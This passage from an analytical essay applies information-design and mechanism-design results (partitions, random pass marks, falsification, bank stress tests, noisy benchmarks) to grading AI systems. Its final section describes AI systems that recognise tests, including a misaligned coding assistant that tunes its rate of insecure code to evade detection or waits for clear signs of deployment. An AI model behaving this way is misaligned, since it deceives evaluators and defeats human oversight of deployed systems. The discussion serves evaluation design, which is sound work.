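With other payoffs, it can be best to do the reverse of an overall grade and tell deployers which kind of risk stands out but not how severe it is. Suppose two scores place each system on a plane, with a typical system at the centre. The regulator's payoff is r² − r⁴, where r is the distance from the centre to the scores deployers expect after seeing the regulator's message. The regulator therefore wants deployers to react to what is unusual about a system, but not to overreact. Suppose also that every direction is equally likely and the true distance is uniform between 0.3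 and 1. Revealing both scores then gives an average payoff of 0.178, and revealing nothing gives 0. The best rule reveals only the direction and gives 0.244. It pools all systems that lie in the same direction from the centre, so the expected scores form a circle with radius 0.65, the average distance.

### The reply: count decisions, not risks

Defenders of short scales can answer that many risks do not require many grades. If a deployer can only release a system or withhold it, the rule of one grade per decision gives two grades, whether the decision depends on one risk or a hundred. The regulator combines the risks into a single grade, and the deployer loses nothing by not seeing each risk separately. The example with two risks and a limit of 0.8 on each works this way.

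The reply is correct, but the number of decisions can grow with the number of risks. A deployer that can switch five safeguards on or off has 32 possible choices. It may need 32 grades, which a profile with two bands for each of five risks would provide. More grades may also be needed when deployers weigh the risks differently. The earlier count of 56 grades for ten adopt-or-decline deployers assumed two risks. With five risks, ten such deployers can divide the state space into as many as 638 regions.

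*Entropy-Regularized Optimal Transport in Information Design* includes a two-dimensional example in which Justiniano, Kleiner and colleagues (2025) search numerically for the best way for a seller to describe the quality of two products. Each product's quality is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2, and a buyer's private valuation of that quality is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The computation starts with 12 pools and merges or removes those that don't help.

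If the buyer wants at most one product, the best rule has at most four pools. They correspond roughly to neither product being good, only the first, only the second, and both. When the first product costs 1 and the second costs 2, two pools are enough. If the buyer may want both products, the best rule can have up to seven pools.

With both prices at 1 and a buyer who wants one product, the four-pool rule earns the seller 0.315 per buyer, compared with 0.283 from revealing the exact qualities and nothing from revealing no information. But Justiniano and colleagues note that full information would be more efficient, and that the seller uses coarse descriptions because they leave buyers with less of the gain. Their result shows that a sender may want few grades in two dimensions, but not that those grades serve the buyer well.

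The choice of pools matters as well as their number. Justiniano and colleagues compare their best rule with one that has the same number of pools but chooses them by a standard method for keeping squared error low. With both prices at 1, the second rule yields only 3% less. When the second product costs 1.5, it yields 0.167, which is less than both the best rule (0.218) and revealing everything (0.198). A regulator should therefore be careful about choosing grades by how accurately they summarise the test results, unless its payoff depends on that accuracy.

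For AI systems, the reply works best when the regulator's grade is used for one known decision, such as whether a government office may use a system. It is less convincing for a public grade, because the regulator cannot list all the decisions that depend on the grade, and different deployers will need different parts of the information.

### What happened when Moody's split its grades

Credit ratings offer evidence on whether people use the information in finer grades. They place credit risk on a single scale, so this evidence helps show how narrow each grade should be, but not how many dimensions to grade. Investors can also adjust a bond's price by any amount, and in theory extra grades help most when people can adjust their response this finely.

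On 26 April 1982, the rating agency Moody's refined its scale for the first time in 73 years. It divided each of its classes from Aa to B into three by adding 1, 2 or 3, so that a bond rated A became A1, A2 or A3. Kliger and Sarig (2000), in *The Information Value of Bond Ratings*, explain that this is a good natural experiment because Moody's did not announce the change beforehand, applied it to all bonds at once, and did not make it in response to any change in the companies' underlying risks. If prices moved, the likely reason was the information in the new grades.

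Kliger and Sarig find that when a company's new grade was better than investors had expected, the value of its debt rose and the value of its shares fell. The opposite happened after worse grades. The total value of the company did not change. We would expect this pattern from news about risk alone, because shareholders keep the gains from a volatile business while lenders bear part of the losses. Option prices also implied that a company's shares would be less volatile after a better grade, which supports this reading.

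Liu, Seyyed and Smith (1999), in *The Independent Impact of Credit Rating Changes*, report a statistically significant change in yields around the same event for bonds that received a worse grade within their old class.

A shift in value between lenders and shareholders need not improve anyone's decisions. *Information asymmetry and firms' credit market access* (Tang, 2009) examined whether finer credit grades changed what companies did. After the refinement, upgraded companies could borrow more cheaply than downgraded ones. They also issued more debt, relied more on debt relative to shares and invested more. Investors already knew part of what the finer grades revealed, since yields before the refinement partly predicted which way a company's grade would move. Even so, the finer grades seem to have changed companies' decisions, which is the test that defenders of short scales propose.

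*Split Bond Ratings and Information Opacity Premiums* (Livingston and Zhou, 2019) compares new corporate bonds that Moody's and its rival S&P rated differently with bonds of similar risk on which the two agreed. Yields were 0.05 percentage points higher when the ratings differed by one step, such as A1 against A2, 0.15 points higher for two steps and 0.20 points higher for three. On a $100 million bond, a one-step disagreement costs the borrower about $50,000 a year. Livingston and Zhou interpret the premium as compensation for uncertainty about the borrower, so it measures the price of disagreement and not the value of a finer scale. Still, it suggests that investors notice distinctions that the old classes were mostly too wide to show.

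Prices may also react to a grade because rules depend on it. In 2005, the investment bank Lehman Brothers began to count the ratings of a third agency, Fitch, when classifying bonds for its indices. In *Bond Ratings Matter*, Chen, Lookman and colleagues (2012) find unusual returns on bonds that this change reclassified as investment grade, even those that did not enter the investment-grade index, although there was no new information about the borrowers. This explanation fits the 1982 refinement less well, because dividing Baa into three moved no bond across the investment-grade boundary between Baa and Ba.

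The earliest ratings show that coarse grades can be informative too. In 1909, John Moody published letter grades for most listed American railroad bonds. No regulation depended on the grades, and *The Value of Ratings* finds that public information largely explained them. Yet yields rose on bonds graded lower than their market prices had implied. Rated bonds also became easier to trade, as the gap between dealers' buying and selling prices fell substantially.

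## The case for grades chosen to change what developers do

The partition theorem assumes that a system's risk and what the regulator can learn about it are fixed. Developers influence both. They choose whether to hand over their test results, whether to apply for a voluntary certificate, which tester to hire, and whether to make a system safer or only make it look safer. A grading rule that developers know in advance can change these choices, so the most informative rule for a fixed set of systems may not be the best one.

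### Uncertain pass marks that draw out evidence

In *Optimal Testing in Disclosure Games*, Lichtig and Mass (2024) study a regulator whose test has only k possible outcomes and a developer that may know more than the test can reveal. The system's safety x lies between 0 and 1. With probability q, the developer has proof of x, which it can show or withhold. It can't forge proof, and if it has none, it can't show that it has none. The regulator chooses a number a, such as the permitted scale of deployment, and loses (x − a)². The developer wants a as high as possible.

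The regulator announces its test first. The developer then decides whether to disclose, the regulator sees the test result, and it chooses a. If the developer has proved x, the regulator sets a equal to x and the test adds nothing. If the developer is silent, the regulator sets a to the expected safety given the silence and the grade. Write a_i for this number after grade i, and T_i(x) for the chance that a system of safety x gets grade i. A developer with proof discloses exactly when

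$$x\ \ge\ \sum_{i=1}^{k}T_i(x)\,a_i .$$

A regulator that picks its test only after the developer has decided can no longer affect disclosure, so it wants the most informative test. Lichtig and Mass prove that this test is a partition into bands, with each boundary halfway between the two neighbouring values of *a*. If the regulator commits to a test beforehand, the best test is randomized.

With two grades, a uniform prior, q = ½ and a fixed pass mark of 0.5, the regulator responds to silence by setting a to 0.207 if the system fails and 0.707 if it passes. A developer who can prove that its system's safety is 0.52 stays silent, because the system is sure to pass and 0.707 is better for the developer than 0.52. The regulator's squared error on a system with safety 0.52 is therefore 0.035, whether or not the developer has proof.

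Now suppose systems at 0.52 pass only 62% of the time. Silence is then worth 0.62 × 0.707 + 0.38 × 0.207, or about 0.517, so the developer shows its proof and the regulator makes no error. For the half of developers who have no proof, the error rises to an average of 0.059, because some of their systems now fail. Averaged over both halves, the error falls to about 0.029. For a system at 0.55, the same change would raise the overall error slightly, from 0.025 to 0.027. Well below 0.5, the regulator gains nothing from such a change, because developers who expect to fail already disclose if their systems are safer than 0.207.

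So the regulator should make the result uncertain only for scores in the middle of the scale, and only as uncertain as needed to get developers to disclose. In Lichtig and Mass's best two-grade test, low scores always fail and high scores always pass. A score x in between passes with probability (x − a₁)/(a₂ − a₁), which makes a developer who has proof just willing to disclose it. The regulator can achieve this by drawing the pass mark at random. In the example, the best pass mark is 0.458 about half the time, 0.542 about a third of the time, and somewhere in between the rest of the time.

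| Two-grade test | Pass mark | Developers with proof who disclose | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen after disclosure | 0.414 | 59% | 0.0156 |
| Best fixed mark, announced first | 0.5 | 59% | 0.0143 |
| Best random mark, announced first | Between 0.458 and 0.542 | 62% | 0.0138 |

If nobody had any proof to disclose, the random mark would do worse than the fixed one, with an error of 0.0216 instead of 0.0208. With disclosure, the random mark does better, but most of the regulator's gain in the table comes from committing to a better fixed mark. Randomizing the mark reduces the remaining error by only 3.5%.

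With more than two grades, the best test still randomizes only between neighbouring grades, so no developer risks dropping from the best grade to the worst. Lichtig and Mass also consider a regulator that can commit to its responses. This regulator rewards some developers who disclose by setting a above the safety they have proved, and it treats developers who disclose nothing more harshly than the evidence warrants. These results depend on the squared loss, and Lichtig and Mass leave other losses for later work.

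A finer split can't replace a lottery here as it did earlier. It preserves the averages that the regulator sees, but a developer who knows how safe its own system is could look up its strip and know the grade in advance. The model is no argument for having few grades either, because it takes the number of grades, k, as given and the regulator uses all of them. Disclosure does reduce the error from using a short scale. Without it, the error with two grades would be 0.0208.

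### Coarse grades that attract applicants

When certification is voluntary, developers who expect a mediocre grade may not apply. Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018), in *Coarse Grades*, show that a certifier who wants only to inform the public should respond by grading less finely. In their model, applying costs the developer c, measured in the same units as quality. The certifier observes every applicant's quality exactly and chooses what to report to minimise the public's average squared error.

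Let quality be uniform between 0 and 1, and let c be 0.2. If the certifier publishes exact scores, a developer at 0.3 gets 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 by applying. The public assumes that an uncertified system has the average quality of all uncertified systems. Only developers above 0.4 apply, so that average is 0.2, and the developer at 0.3 gets more by staying out.

The certifier could instead announce only "pass" for systems between 0.2 and 0.4 and publish exact scores above that. A pass then signals an expected quality of 0.3, while the expected quality of uncertified systems drops to 0.1. The difference of 0.2 just covers the cost, so the developer at 0.3 applies. Nobody above 0.4 drops out, and the public can tell mediocre systems from bad ones. Harbaugh and Rasmusen call this an *honors* scheme.

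| Cost of applying | Error with exact scores | Error with pass or fail | Error with honors scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0007 | 0.0208 | 0.0002 |
| 0.2 | 0.0053 | 0.0208 | 0.0013 |
| 0.4 | 0.0427 | 0.0208 | 0.0107 |
| 0.5 | 0.0833 | 0.0208 | 0.0208 |

They prove that reporting every applicant's exact score is never the best scheme, whatever the distribution of quality, and that the best scheme is always either an honors scheme or a simple pass mark. If low quality is more common than high quality, a simple pass mark can be best. For example, if the density of quality falls linearly to zero, a pass mark is best once the cost of applying, c, exceeds about 0.41. If high quality is more common, exact scores can attract no applicants at all. With a density of 2q, where q is quality, no developer would apply for an exact score at a cost above ⅓, but some would still apply for a pass at any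 cost below ⅔.

The model yields partitions by assumption, because it doesn't let the certifier use chance. It favors few grades only when applying is expensive. At a cost of 0.1, the honors scheme pools a tenth of the scale into "pass" and reports everything above 0.2 exactly, which takes an unlimited number of grades. The model therefore mainly supports a wide lowest passing grade. Several coarse grades can also be best if the public already expects more of some developers than of others, since a silver label that is worth its cost to an obscure firm may be worthless to a famous one.

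This reason for coarse grades does not apply where testing is compulsory. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found that only 5 of 174 voluntary environmental labels in OECD countries gave exact grades or more than a few levels, while all five compulsory labels did. In the United States, for example, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance meets a standard, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label shows its energy use. Five compulsory labels are a small sample, and governments may have had other reasons for the detail.

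### Tests that the seller chooses

Pass/fail tests may also be common because the tested party prefers them. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) models a seller who does not yet know the quality of its product. The seller secretly chooses a test, which may fail to produce a result, and then decides whether to show any result it gets. Buyers who see no result don't know which test the seller took, or whether the seller has no result or is hiding a bad one. They pay the product's expected value given what they have seen.

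When a seller shows no test result, the price buyers will pay depends on which test they believe it used. Suppose they expect test A, but would pay less after silence if they knew the seller had used test B. The seller would then secretly switch to B, show any good results, and otherwise stay silent and receive the higher price that goes with A. Such a switch is profitable unless the seller is already using the test with the lowest price after silence. DeMarzo and colleagues call this the *minimum principle*.

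The price when the seller shows no result depends only on which results the seller hides. Dividing the results it shows into finer grades doesn't change that price, so the seller has no reason to pay for a finer test. If a pass/fail test is cheaper or more likely to produce a result, the seller chooses it.

It also chooses one that is too easy. Let quality be uniform, and suppose half of all tests produce no result. With a pass mark of s, the price after silence is

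$$N(s)=\frac{1+s^2}{2(1+s)},$$

which is lowest at s = 0.414, where N(s) is also 0.414. A product that barely passes is then worth no more than the average product without a result, yet buyers pay 0.707 for it. The test removes 21% of buyers' uncertainty about quality. If a regulator forbade pass marks below 0.618, sellers would use exactly that mark and the test would remove 27%. Exact results would remove 31%.

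The seller's test is a partition with two grades, but that doesn't mean two grades serve buyers well. In the example, a higher pass mark recovers more than half of what buyers lose by not seeing exact results. DeMarzo and colleagues find that when testing costs vary, a minimum standard has the further advantage that fewer sellers spend money on tests. A monopoly certifier that charges a fee would already set a higher standard than sellers choose, but fewer sellers would get tested.

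### Scores that developers can falsify

The models so far assume that nobody can tamper with the test. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, let a developer secretly alter what the test measures, at a cost. The receiver wants to approve only systems that meet a standard. The best test sets a stricter pass mark than that standard and gives some systems below the standard a chance of approval.

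Both features appear in a simple case. Let true safety be uniform between 0 and 1, and suppose deployers want only systems at 0.5 or above. Approval is worth 1 to the developer, and falsely raising a score by 0.6 costs 1, with smaller increases costing proportionately less. If the pass mark is 0.5, every developer whose system falls short gains by falsifying its score, so every system passes. If the mark is 1, falsification is worthwhile only for developers with systems above 0.4. All the systems that meet the deployers' standard still pass, but so do those between 0.4 and 0.5, which make up a sixth of those that pass.

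The regulator can't raise the mark any further, but it can approve systems that score between 0.4 and 0.5 by lottery, with a chance that rises with the score from zero to one sixth. A developer at 0.45 then has a 1 in 12 chance of approval without falsifying anything. Faking a score of 1 would cost it 11/12 and guarantee an approval worth 1. The net gain of 1/12 is the same as its expected gain from reporting honestly, so it has no reason to cheat. The share of substandard systems among those that pass falls from 17% to 1.6%.

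No partition could achieve this, because every developer within 0.6 below a score that is certain to pass would falsify results to reach it. Two grades are still enough. In the *Supplement to "Test Design Under Falsification"*, Perez-Richet and Skreta prove that when falsification is secret, a test that reports only "approve" or "reject" can reproduce the outcome of any other test. But they find that a regulator with some means of detecting falsification needs more grades to make full use of it. With more grades, the regulator can devalue suspicious results instead of only accepting or rejecting them, which makes cheating less profitable.

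Perversely, the stricter mark works by forcing honest developers to cheat. In the example, the developer of a system with a true safety of 0.7 must fake a score of 1, which costs half the value of approval. On average, developers that meet the standard spend 42% of that value on falsification. A 2021 version of *Test Design under Falsification* warns that this waste can be large and may harm society. It also describes a test that gives nobody a reason to falsify. That test leaves developers strictly better off, although it is not the best test for the receiver.

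### Manipulation or improvement

Regulators usually want developers to respond to tests by making their systems safer. In *Multi-dimensional Test Design*, Qiu and Shan (2025) use a model with two criteria, each with a pass/fail test, to compare this response with falsification. The regulator's first priority is to avoid approving any unqualified candidate, and its second is to approve as many qualified ones as possible. It chooses how strict each test is and whether to run the tests together, in a fixed order or in a random order.

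Their banking example shows why the order matters. Suppose a bank must hold enough liquid assets and also meet a leverage requirement. If a supervisor checks liquidity first, the bank can buy liquid assets for that check and sell them before the leverage check. Checking both at once forces the bank to meet both requirements with a single balance sheet. Similarly, if one test measured how often an AI system refused dangerous requests and a later one measured how often it refused harmless ones, a developer could submit a cautious configuration to the first and a permissive one to the second.

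Qiu and Shan find that when candidates only manipulate, the best procedure is to give the tests in a fixed order, rather than jointly, and to make them stricter than the true criteria. Some strictness is unavoidable because unqualified candidates could otherwise fake their way to a pass. But strict tests also shut out qualified candidates who find it too burdensome to exaggerate enough, and a fixed order makes it easier for them to pass.

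If candidates really improve, the regulator should set the tests at the true criteria and run them together. Anyone who passes is then qualified, so the regulator doesn't need a safety margin. Under mild conditions a random order can work equally well, because a candidate who doesn't know which test comes first may decide to prepare for both. Qiu and Shan also show that if each test reveals the candidate's exact score instead of only a pass or fail, the regulator should still use a fixed order for candidates who manipulate and joint testing for candidates who improve.

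To apply this result, a regulator has to know whether to expect developers to manipulate the tests or actually improve. Strict tests in a fixed order would make some developers who were ready to improve do more than the true criteria require, while lenient joint tests would let manipulators pass.

### Bank stress tests and the hidden model

Bank supervisors have long graded firms that react to the grades. In a stress test, the Federal Reserve uses its own models to project how much capital each large bank would lose in a hypothetical recession. Banks have complained for years that they cannot predict the outcome because the Fed does not fully disclose those models. Daniel Tarullo, then a Fed governor, defended the practice in 2016: "Full disclosure would permit firms to game the system."

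Leitner and Williams (2020) examine this argument in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*. A bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one, and it knows what the risky asset would be worth in a crisis. It prefers the risky asset even when that choice is bad for society. The regulator's model gives only a noisy estimate of the risky asset's value. If the bank holds the risky asset and the estimate is below the pass mark, the bank fails the test and must switch to the safe asset at a cost.

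Suppose the asset's crisis value ω is uniform between 0 and 1, society gains ω − 0.5 if the bank holds it, and the regulator's model passes it with probability 0.25 + 0.5ω. The bank gains 1 if it buys the asset and passes, and loses 1 if it buys and fails.

- If the regulator reveals the model's estimate in advance, the bank buys whenever it will pass, even if it knows that the asset is bad. Society gains 0.042 on average.
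- If the regulator keeps the estimate secret, the bank buys only if its chance of passing is at least one half, which happens when ω is at least 0.5. Society gains 0.083, compared with 0.125 if the regulator knew ω itself.

Secrecy makes the bank use its own knowledge, but it can deter the bank from buying good assets. If the bank lost 3 instead of 1 by failing, it would need a 75% chance of passing and would never buy, so society would gain nothing. The regulator can solve this by lowering the pass mark. If the chance of passing rises to 0.56 + 0.375ω, the bank again buys whenever ω is at least 0.5, and society gains 0.109. Leitner and Williams prove that secrecy is always better than full disclosure if the regulator can adjust the pass mark freely.

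The result can reverse if one pass mark must suit very different banks. Suppose half of the banks hardly mind failing and the other half will not risk it at all. If the regulator keeps its estimate secret, the first half buys everything and the second half buys nothing. Society then gains at most 0.021, half of what it gains when the regulator reveals the estimate. Leitner and Williams also find cases where it is best to reveal only whether the estimate is very high.

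A hidden model can have the same effect as a random pass mark. Lichtig and Mass interpret their random marks as uncertain evaluation standards, and they give the Fed's confidential models as an example. But a hidden model gives every bank with the same portfolio the same result, so it is a partition that the banks cannot see. A regulator could likewise draw one secret pass mark for each round of tests and apply it to every system, as long as neither the developers nor those who act on the grades know the mark.

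### From a verdict to a number

Until 2020, the Fed could object to a bank's plans for dividends and share buybacks if the bank's projected capital in a stress test fell below the required minimum. Since then, the test has set a *stress capital buffer*, the capital each bank must hold above that minimum. The buffer is the projected fall in the bank's capital ratio plus a year of planned dividends, and is at least 2.5% of the bank's risk-weighted assets.

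A pass/fail verdict puts strong pressure on banks close to the line and little on the others. With a buffer, nearly every bank benefits from lowering its projected losses, whether by taking less risk or by learning what the Fed's model overlooks. Fine-grained results are useful here because a bank can adjust its capital by any amount. The rule still pools the strongest banks, because all those with a calculated buffer below 2.5% face the same requirement.

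With a number, every error in the test also changes the bank's capital requirement, whereas a pass-or-fail verdict would change only for banks near the line. This has been one of the banks' main complaints, and industry groups sued the Fed in December 2024 for more transparency and a say in how it designs the tests. *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reported that the largest banks' total capital fell by less in the June 2026 test than in any year since the 2020 reform. The Fed nevertheless left their buffers unchanged while it considered a redesign.

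The Fed adopted that redesign on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one. It will invite comments on its scenarios and models every year and average each bank's results over two years, according to Campbell (2026) in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. The averaging starts in 2028, and the Fed expects the changes to cut the yearly volatility of capital requirements by about half without materially changing their overall level, according to a Chinese news report by 鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*.

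The estimate is plausible. Consecutive two-year averages share one test result, so the change between them is half the difference between two results taken two years apart. If results vary independently from year to year, that change is typically half as large as the change between consecutive single results. The drawback of averaging is that when a bank becomes riskier, only half of the increase shows up in the first year.

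The dissenting governor, Michael Barr, warned that the changes would significantly weaken the test and so make banks less resilient, 鲍 reports. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the think tank Better Markets, would stop using the test to set capital requirements at all. He thinks it would be more useful as a flexible tool for finding weaknesses and challenging banks' assumptions. Banking groups replied that openness would make the test more accurate and let banks plan their capital more carefully.

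Leitner and Williams's model supports part of each side's case. Openness invites gaming, but secrecy can do more harm than good when banks differ a great deal, as large banks do. A regulator that publishes its model may not always need to set a stricter standard in return, because when banks hardly mind failing, the best pass mark can be higher under secrecy than under openness. Leitner and Williams also suggest a risk from partial openness. In 2019 the Fed began to show how its models treat certain hypothetical loan portfolios, and banks may crowd into similar portfolios because they can predict how the test will treat them.

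### The price of unpredictable standards

Uncertainty about a standard discourages good projects as well as bad ones. Leitner and Williams cite a 2016 study by Stefan Gissler, Jeremy Oldfather and Doriana Ruffino, which suggests that banks lent less for mortgages while they were unsure what new mortgage rules would require. That uncertainty came from unfinished rules, not a deliberately secret test, so the study shows that uncertainty can discourage lending but not how large the effect would be under a well-designed test. A developer faces the same difficulty if it must spend heavily on training a system before learning the standard.

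The benefits of uncertainty vary widely between the models. In the disclosure example, the random pass mark reduced the regulator's error by only 3.5% compared with the best fixed mark. That seems too little to justify abandoning equal treatment and an easily audited rule. In the stress-test example, secrecy doubled society's gain, and where falsification was possible, a lottery removed about nine tenths of the substandard systems that would otherwise have passed. Uncertainty helps most when developers can easily tailor a system to a known test.

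If the regulator publishes the standard but keeps the test questions secret, developers know what to aim for and still find it hard to prepare for the test alone. If it hides the standard itself, developers who want to improve may not know what to improve. Even a secret mark has to change from time to time, because developers learn where it is by comparing results. Two identical systems tested in different years may then get different grades.

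All of these schemes depend on the regulator's commitment. Once a developer has decided whether to disclose, Lichtig and Mass's regulator would prefer a fixed and more informative test to the random one it promised. Leitner and Williams's regulator sometimes has to fail a bank even though its own estimate suggests that passing it would be better. If it passes such banks instead, secrecy is still better than full disclosure in their model, but the threat of failure is weaker.

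## The objection that AI tests do not observe true capability

In the partition theorem, a regulator can base each grade on a system's true risk. Real regulators see only a system's answers to a finite number of test questions, and the same system can score differently on two runs of the same test. A grading rule with no built-in randomness can therefore still grade systems partly by chance.

### A fixed line on a noisy score

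Let ω be a system's true capability to behave safely. Suppose its test score is ω plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ, and the regulator passes every score above a line c. The chance that the system passes is then

$$\pi(\omega)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\omega-c}{\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This chance is never exactly 0 or 1, so the rule is a partition of scores but a randomised rule on true capability. A system one standard deviation below the line passes 16% of the time, and one exactly on the line passes half the time.

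Noise in the test scores means that two identical systems can get different grades, so the regulator loses the main advantage of a deterministic rule. An auditor can still check that every system scoring above the line passed, but not that every passing system was good enough. The noise has the same effect as the random pass marks that Lichtig and Mass recommend, except that their regulator chooses how much randomness to use.

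Retesting makes the problem worse. If a developer can run the test five times and keep the best result, a system one standard deviation below the line has a 58% chance of passing.

| True capability | Passes a single test | Passes at least one of five | Passes on the average of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations below the line | 2.3% | 10.9% | Under 0.01% |
| 1 below | 15.9% | 57.8% | 1.3% |
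| On the line | 50% | 96.9% | 50% |
| 1 above | 84.1% | 99.99% | 98.7% |

A regulator that expects five attempts could bring the 58% back down to 16% by raising the line about 0.8 standard deviations. A developer that took the test only once with a system one standard deviation above the old line would then pass 57% of the time instead of 84%. Averaging all five results works much better, but the regulator has to know about every attempt, including private ones.

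The figures are based on the assumption that errors are independent. If every attempt uses the same questions and those questions happen to suit a system, the same error occurs each time, and retesting and averaging do not remove it.

### Grading the evidence instead

Defenders of the theorem can reply that the regulator doesn't need to see the true state. They can treat the evidence s as the state and replace the payoffs with their expected values given that evidence:

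$$\tilde W(a,s)=E[\,W(a,\omega)\mid s\,],\qquad \tilde G(a,s)=E[\,G(a,\omega)\mid s\,].$$

The regulator and the receivers care about expected payoffs, so they behave as they would if s were the true state. If the evidence is atomless, some best rule with K grades is therefore a partition of the evidence. Normally distributed error also helps to meet the condition that payoffs be real analytic, because averaging a kinked payoff over the error makes it a real analytic function of the score.

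Test scores are not quite atomless, however, because a benchmark with 100 questions, each marked right or wrong, has only 101 possible scores. Suppose a system's safety is the share of all relevant requests that it would handle safely, and this share is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If the test draws 100 requests at random, each score has a probability of about 1%. In the earlier example, where deployers adopted passing systems with an expected safety of at least 0.72, 56% of systems passed an exact test. With 100 questions, at most 55.4% can pass without a lottery and 55.6% with one. With ten questions, at most 45.5% can pass without a lottery and 51.7% with one.

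A regulator could make its evidence formally atomless by recording something continuous, such as how long the system took to answer. But if response time had nothing to do with safety, using it to decide marginal cases would in effect be a lottery, like using the last digits of application numbers.

Under this reply, the theorem still holds, but it applies to test scores rather than true capability. The best partition of scores makes the best use of a given test, but the test may be poor. What the test fails to measure adds a *measurement loss* to the coarseness loss, and no choice of grades can recover it.

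### When extra grades report noise

The same example shows the two losses separately. If a system handles s out of n requests safely, its expected safety is (s + 1)/(n + 2). Knowing the exact score removes a fraction n/(n + 2) of the uncertainty about safety. The table adds the effect of grouping the scores into grades as evenly as possible.

| Test | 2 grades | 3 grades | 5 grades | Exact score |
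|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 questions | 62.5% | 74.2% | 80.3% | 83.3% |
| 100 questions | 73.5% | 87.1% | 94.1% | 98.0% |
| No error | 75% | 88.9% | 96% | 100% |

With ten questions and three grades, 25.8% of the uncertainty remains. The short test accounts for 16.7 percentage points of this and the coarse grades for the other 9.1. A regulator gains more from asking 90 more questions, which raises the share of uncertainty removed from 74.2% to 87.1%, than from publishing the exact score.

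Extra grades can mislead a deployer that takes scores at face value, especially when systems are very similar. A deployer that knows how noisy the test is avoids this by giving small differences little weight. Suppose the leading systems all handle between 88% and 92% of requests safely, with every value in that range equally likely. On a 100-question test, the error in each score has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, while the systems' true safety has a standard deviation of only 1.2. Differences in true safety therefore account for only 13% of the variation in scores. A deployer that took each score literally would have an average squared error nearly seven times as large as one that ignored the scores and assumed 90% for every system.

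A system with a true accuracy of 90% would outscore one with 92% about a quarter of the time if each faced its own random set of 100 questions. Separate grades for these two systems based on such a test would mostly reflect luck. Each system would need to answer about 1,600 questions for the expected difference between their scores to be twice its standard error.

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) describes an analysis of 60 widely used AI benchmarks, 29 of which showed high or very high saturation, meaning that the leading systems' scores were bunched together. It also describes a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Saturation doesn't make a benchmark invalid, as the paper points out, but it makes a small difference in scores weaker evidence of a real difference in capability.

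More grades therefore need better tests. A regulator can check whether its tests are good enough by retesting some systems on fresh questions and counting how many change grade. If many do, it should merge grades or lengthen the test.

### A prior that moves

The best cutoffs between grades also depend on the prior, which a regulator has to estimate from past systems, and newer systems may be quite different. Three equal bands remove 88.9% of the uncertainty when risk is uniform between 0 and 1. If risk shifts to between 0.5 and 1.5 and the cutoffs stay at 1/3 and 2/3, no system gets the lowest-risk grade, one in six gets the middle grade and the rest get the highest. The same cutoffs then remove only 41.7% of the uncertainty.

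That figure applies only if deployers know about the shift. If they still think the highest-risk grade means an average risk of 0.83 when that grade's average has risen to 1.08, their squared error is 22% larger than if they ignored the grades but knew the new overall average. Deployers that would otherwise keep assuming the old overall average of 0.5 are still much better off with the grades.

The regulator could move its cutoffs to 0.83 and 1.17, which would restore the share of uncertainty the grades remove to the original 88.9%. But a system with a risk of 0.8 would then go from the highest-risk grade to the lowest without becoming safer. The regulator could avoid this by keeping the old cutoffs and splitting the highest-risk grade at 1.08 to make a fourth. The grades would then remove 85.1% of the uncertainty, and a system that got one of the two lower-risk grades before the shift would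 still get it.

If the regulator doesn't know which of the two priors is right, it can also choose cutoffs that work tolerably well under both. With cutoffs at 0.5 and 1, three grades remove 75% of the uncertainty in either case, although one grade always goes unused. This choice loses 14 percentage points if the shift doesn't happen and gains 33 if it does.

These changes are unnecessary when the lines between grades follow fixed decisions. If deployers refuse every system with a risk above 0.5, and nearly all new systems exceed that, deployers still get the information they need when nearly all systems receive the same grade. Drift is a problem mainly for grades meant to describe the level of risk.

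### Systems that recognise a test

Random error doesn't depend on the grading rule. A system that behaves differently when tested creates a harder problem, and it can do this without human-like intentions. Volkswagen, for example, programmed some of its diesel cars to detect an emissions test and temporarily switch to a low-emission mode.

Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, argue that evaluations of advanced AI must allow for systems that reason about the test. In their example, a company gives a coding assistant 1,000 tests and deploys it on 10,000 tasks only if it writes no insecure code in any test. Before the tests, there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning that it prefers to write insecure code once deployed.

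The value of the 1,000 tests depends on what a misaligned system can do:

| Behaviour of a misaligned system | Chance it passes | Chance that a passing system is misaligned | Expected insecure outputs if it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes insecure code at a fixed rate of 1% | 0.004% | 0.004% | 100 |
| Can't tell tests from real use, and picks the best rate for its aims | 37% | 27% | 10 |
| Always recognises a test | 100% | 50% | 10,000 |

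In the middle case, the system gains nothing from well-behaved use, so it writes insecure code about once in every 1,000 tasks. A higher rate would do more damage after deployment but make detection too likely. With 10,000 tests instead of 1,000, the chance of passing would stay at about 37%, but the expected number of insecure outputs after deployment would fall from ten to one. A pass would be no better evidence that a system was aligned, but a mistaken pass would do less harm.

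In the last case, extra tests achieve nothing. They can also achieve nothing if the system recognises real use only occasionally, because it can behave well whenever it is unsure and wait for an unmistakable sign of real use, which the tests never contain. Kovařík and colleagues add that the company may fail to recognise harmful output, or may take it for an honest mistake.

The reply that the theorem can be applied to evidence assumes a fixed relationship between a system's true risk and its score. The reply is weaker if systems adapt to the grading rule, as developers did in the previous section, because moving a line between grades changes the scores. The regulator then can't collect scores under one rule, find the best partition of them and expect the scores to stay the same under the new rule.

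Kovařík and colleagues call for extending economists' work on mechanism and information design to this problem, to find out in general what tests can and can't achieve. They mention models in which a designer chooses the order of events and what each participant learns. These models assume *perfect recall*, meaning that participants remember what they have already done and seen. In a well-designed AI test, the deployed copy of the system can't recall whether it has been tested, so the existing results don't cover such tests.

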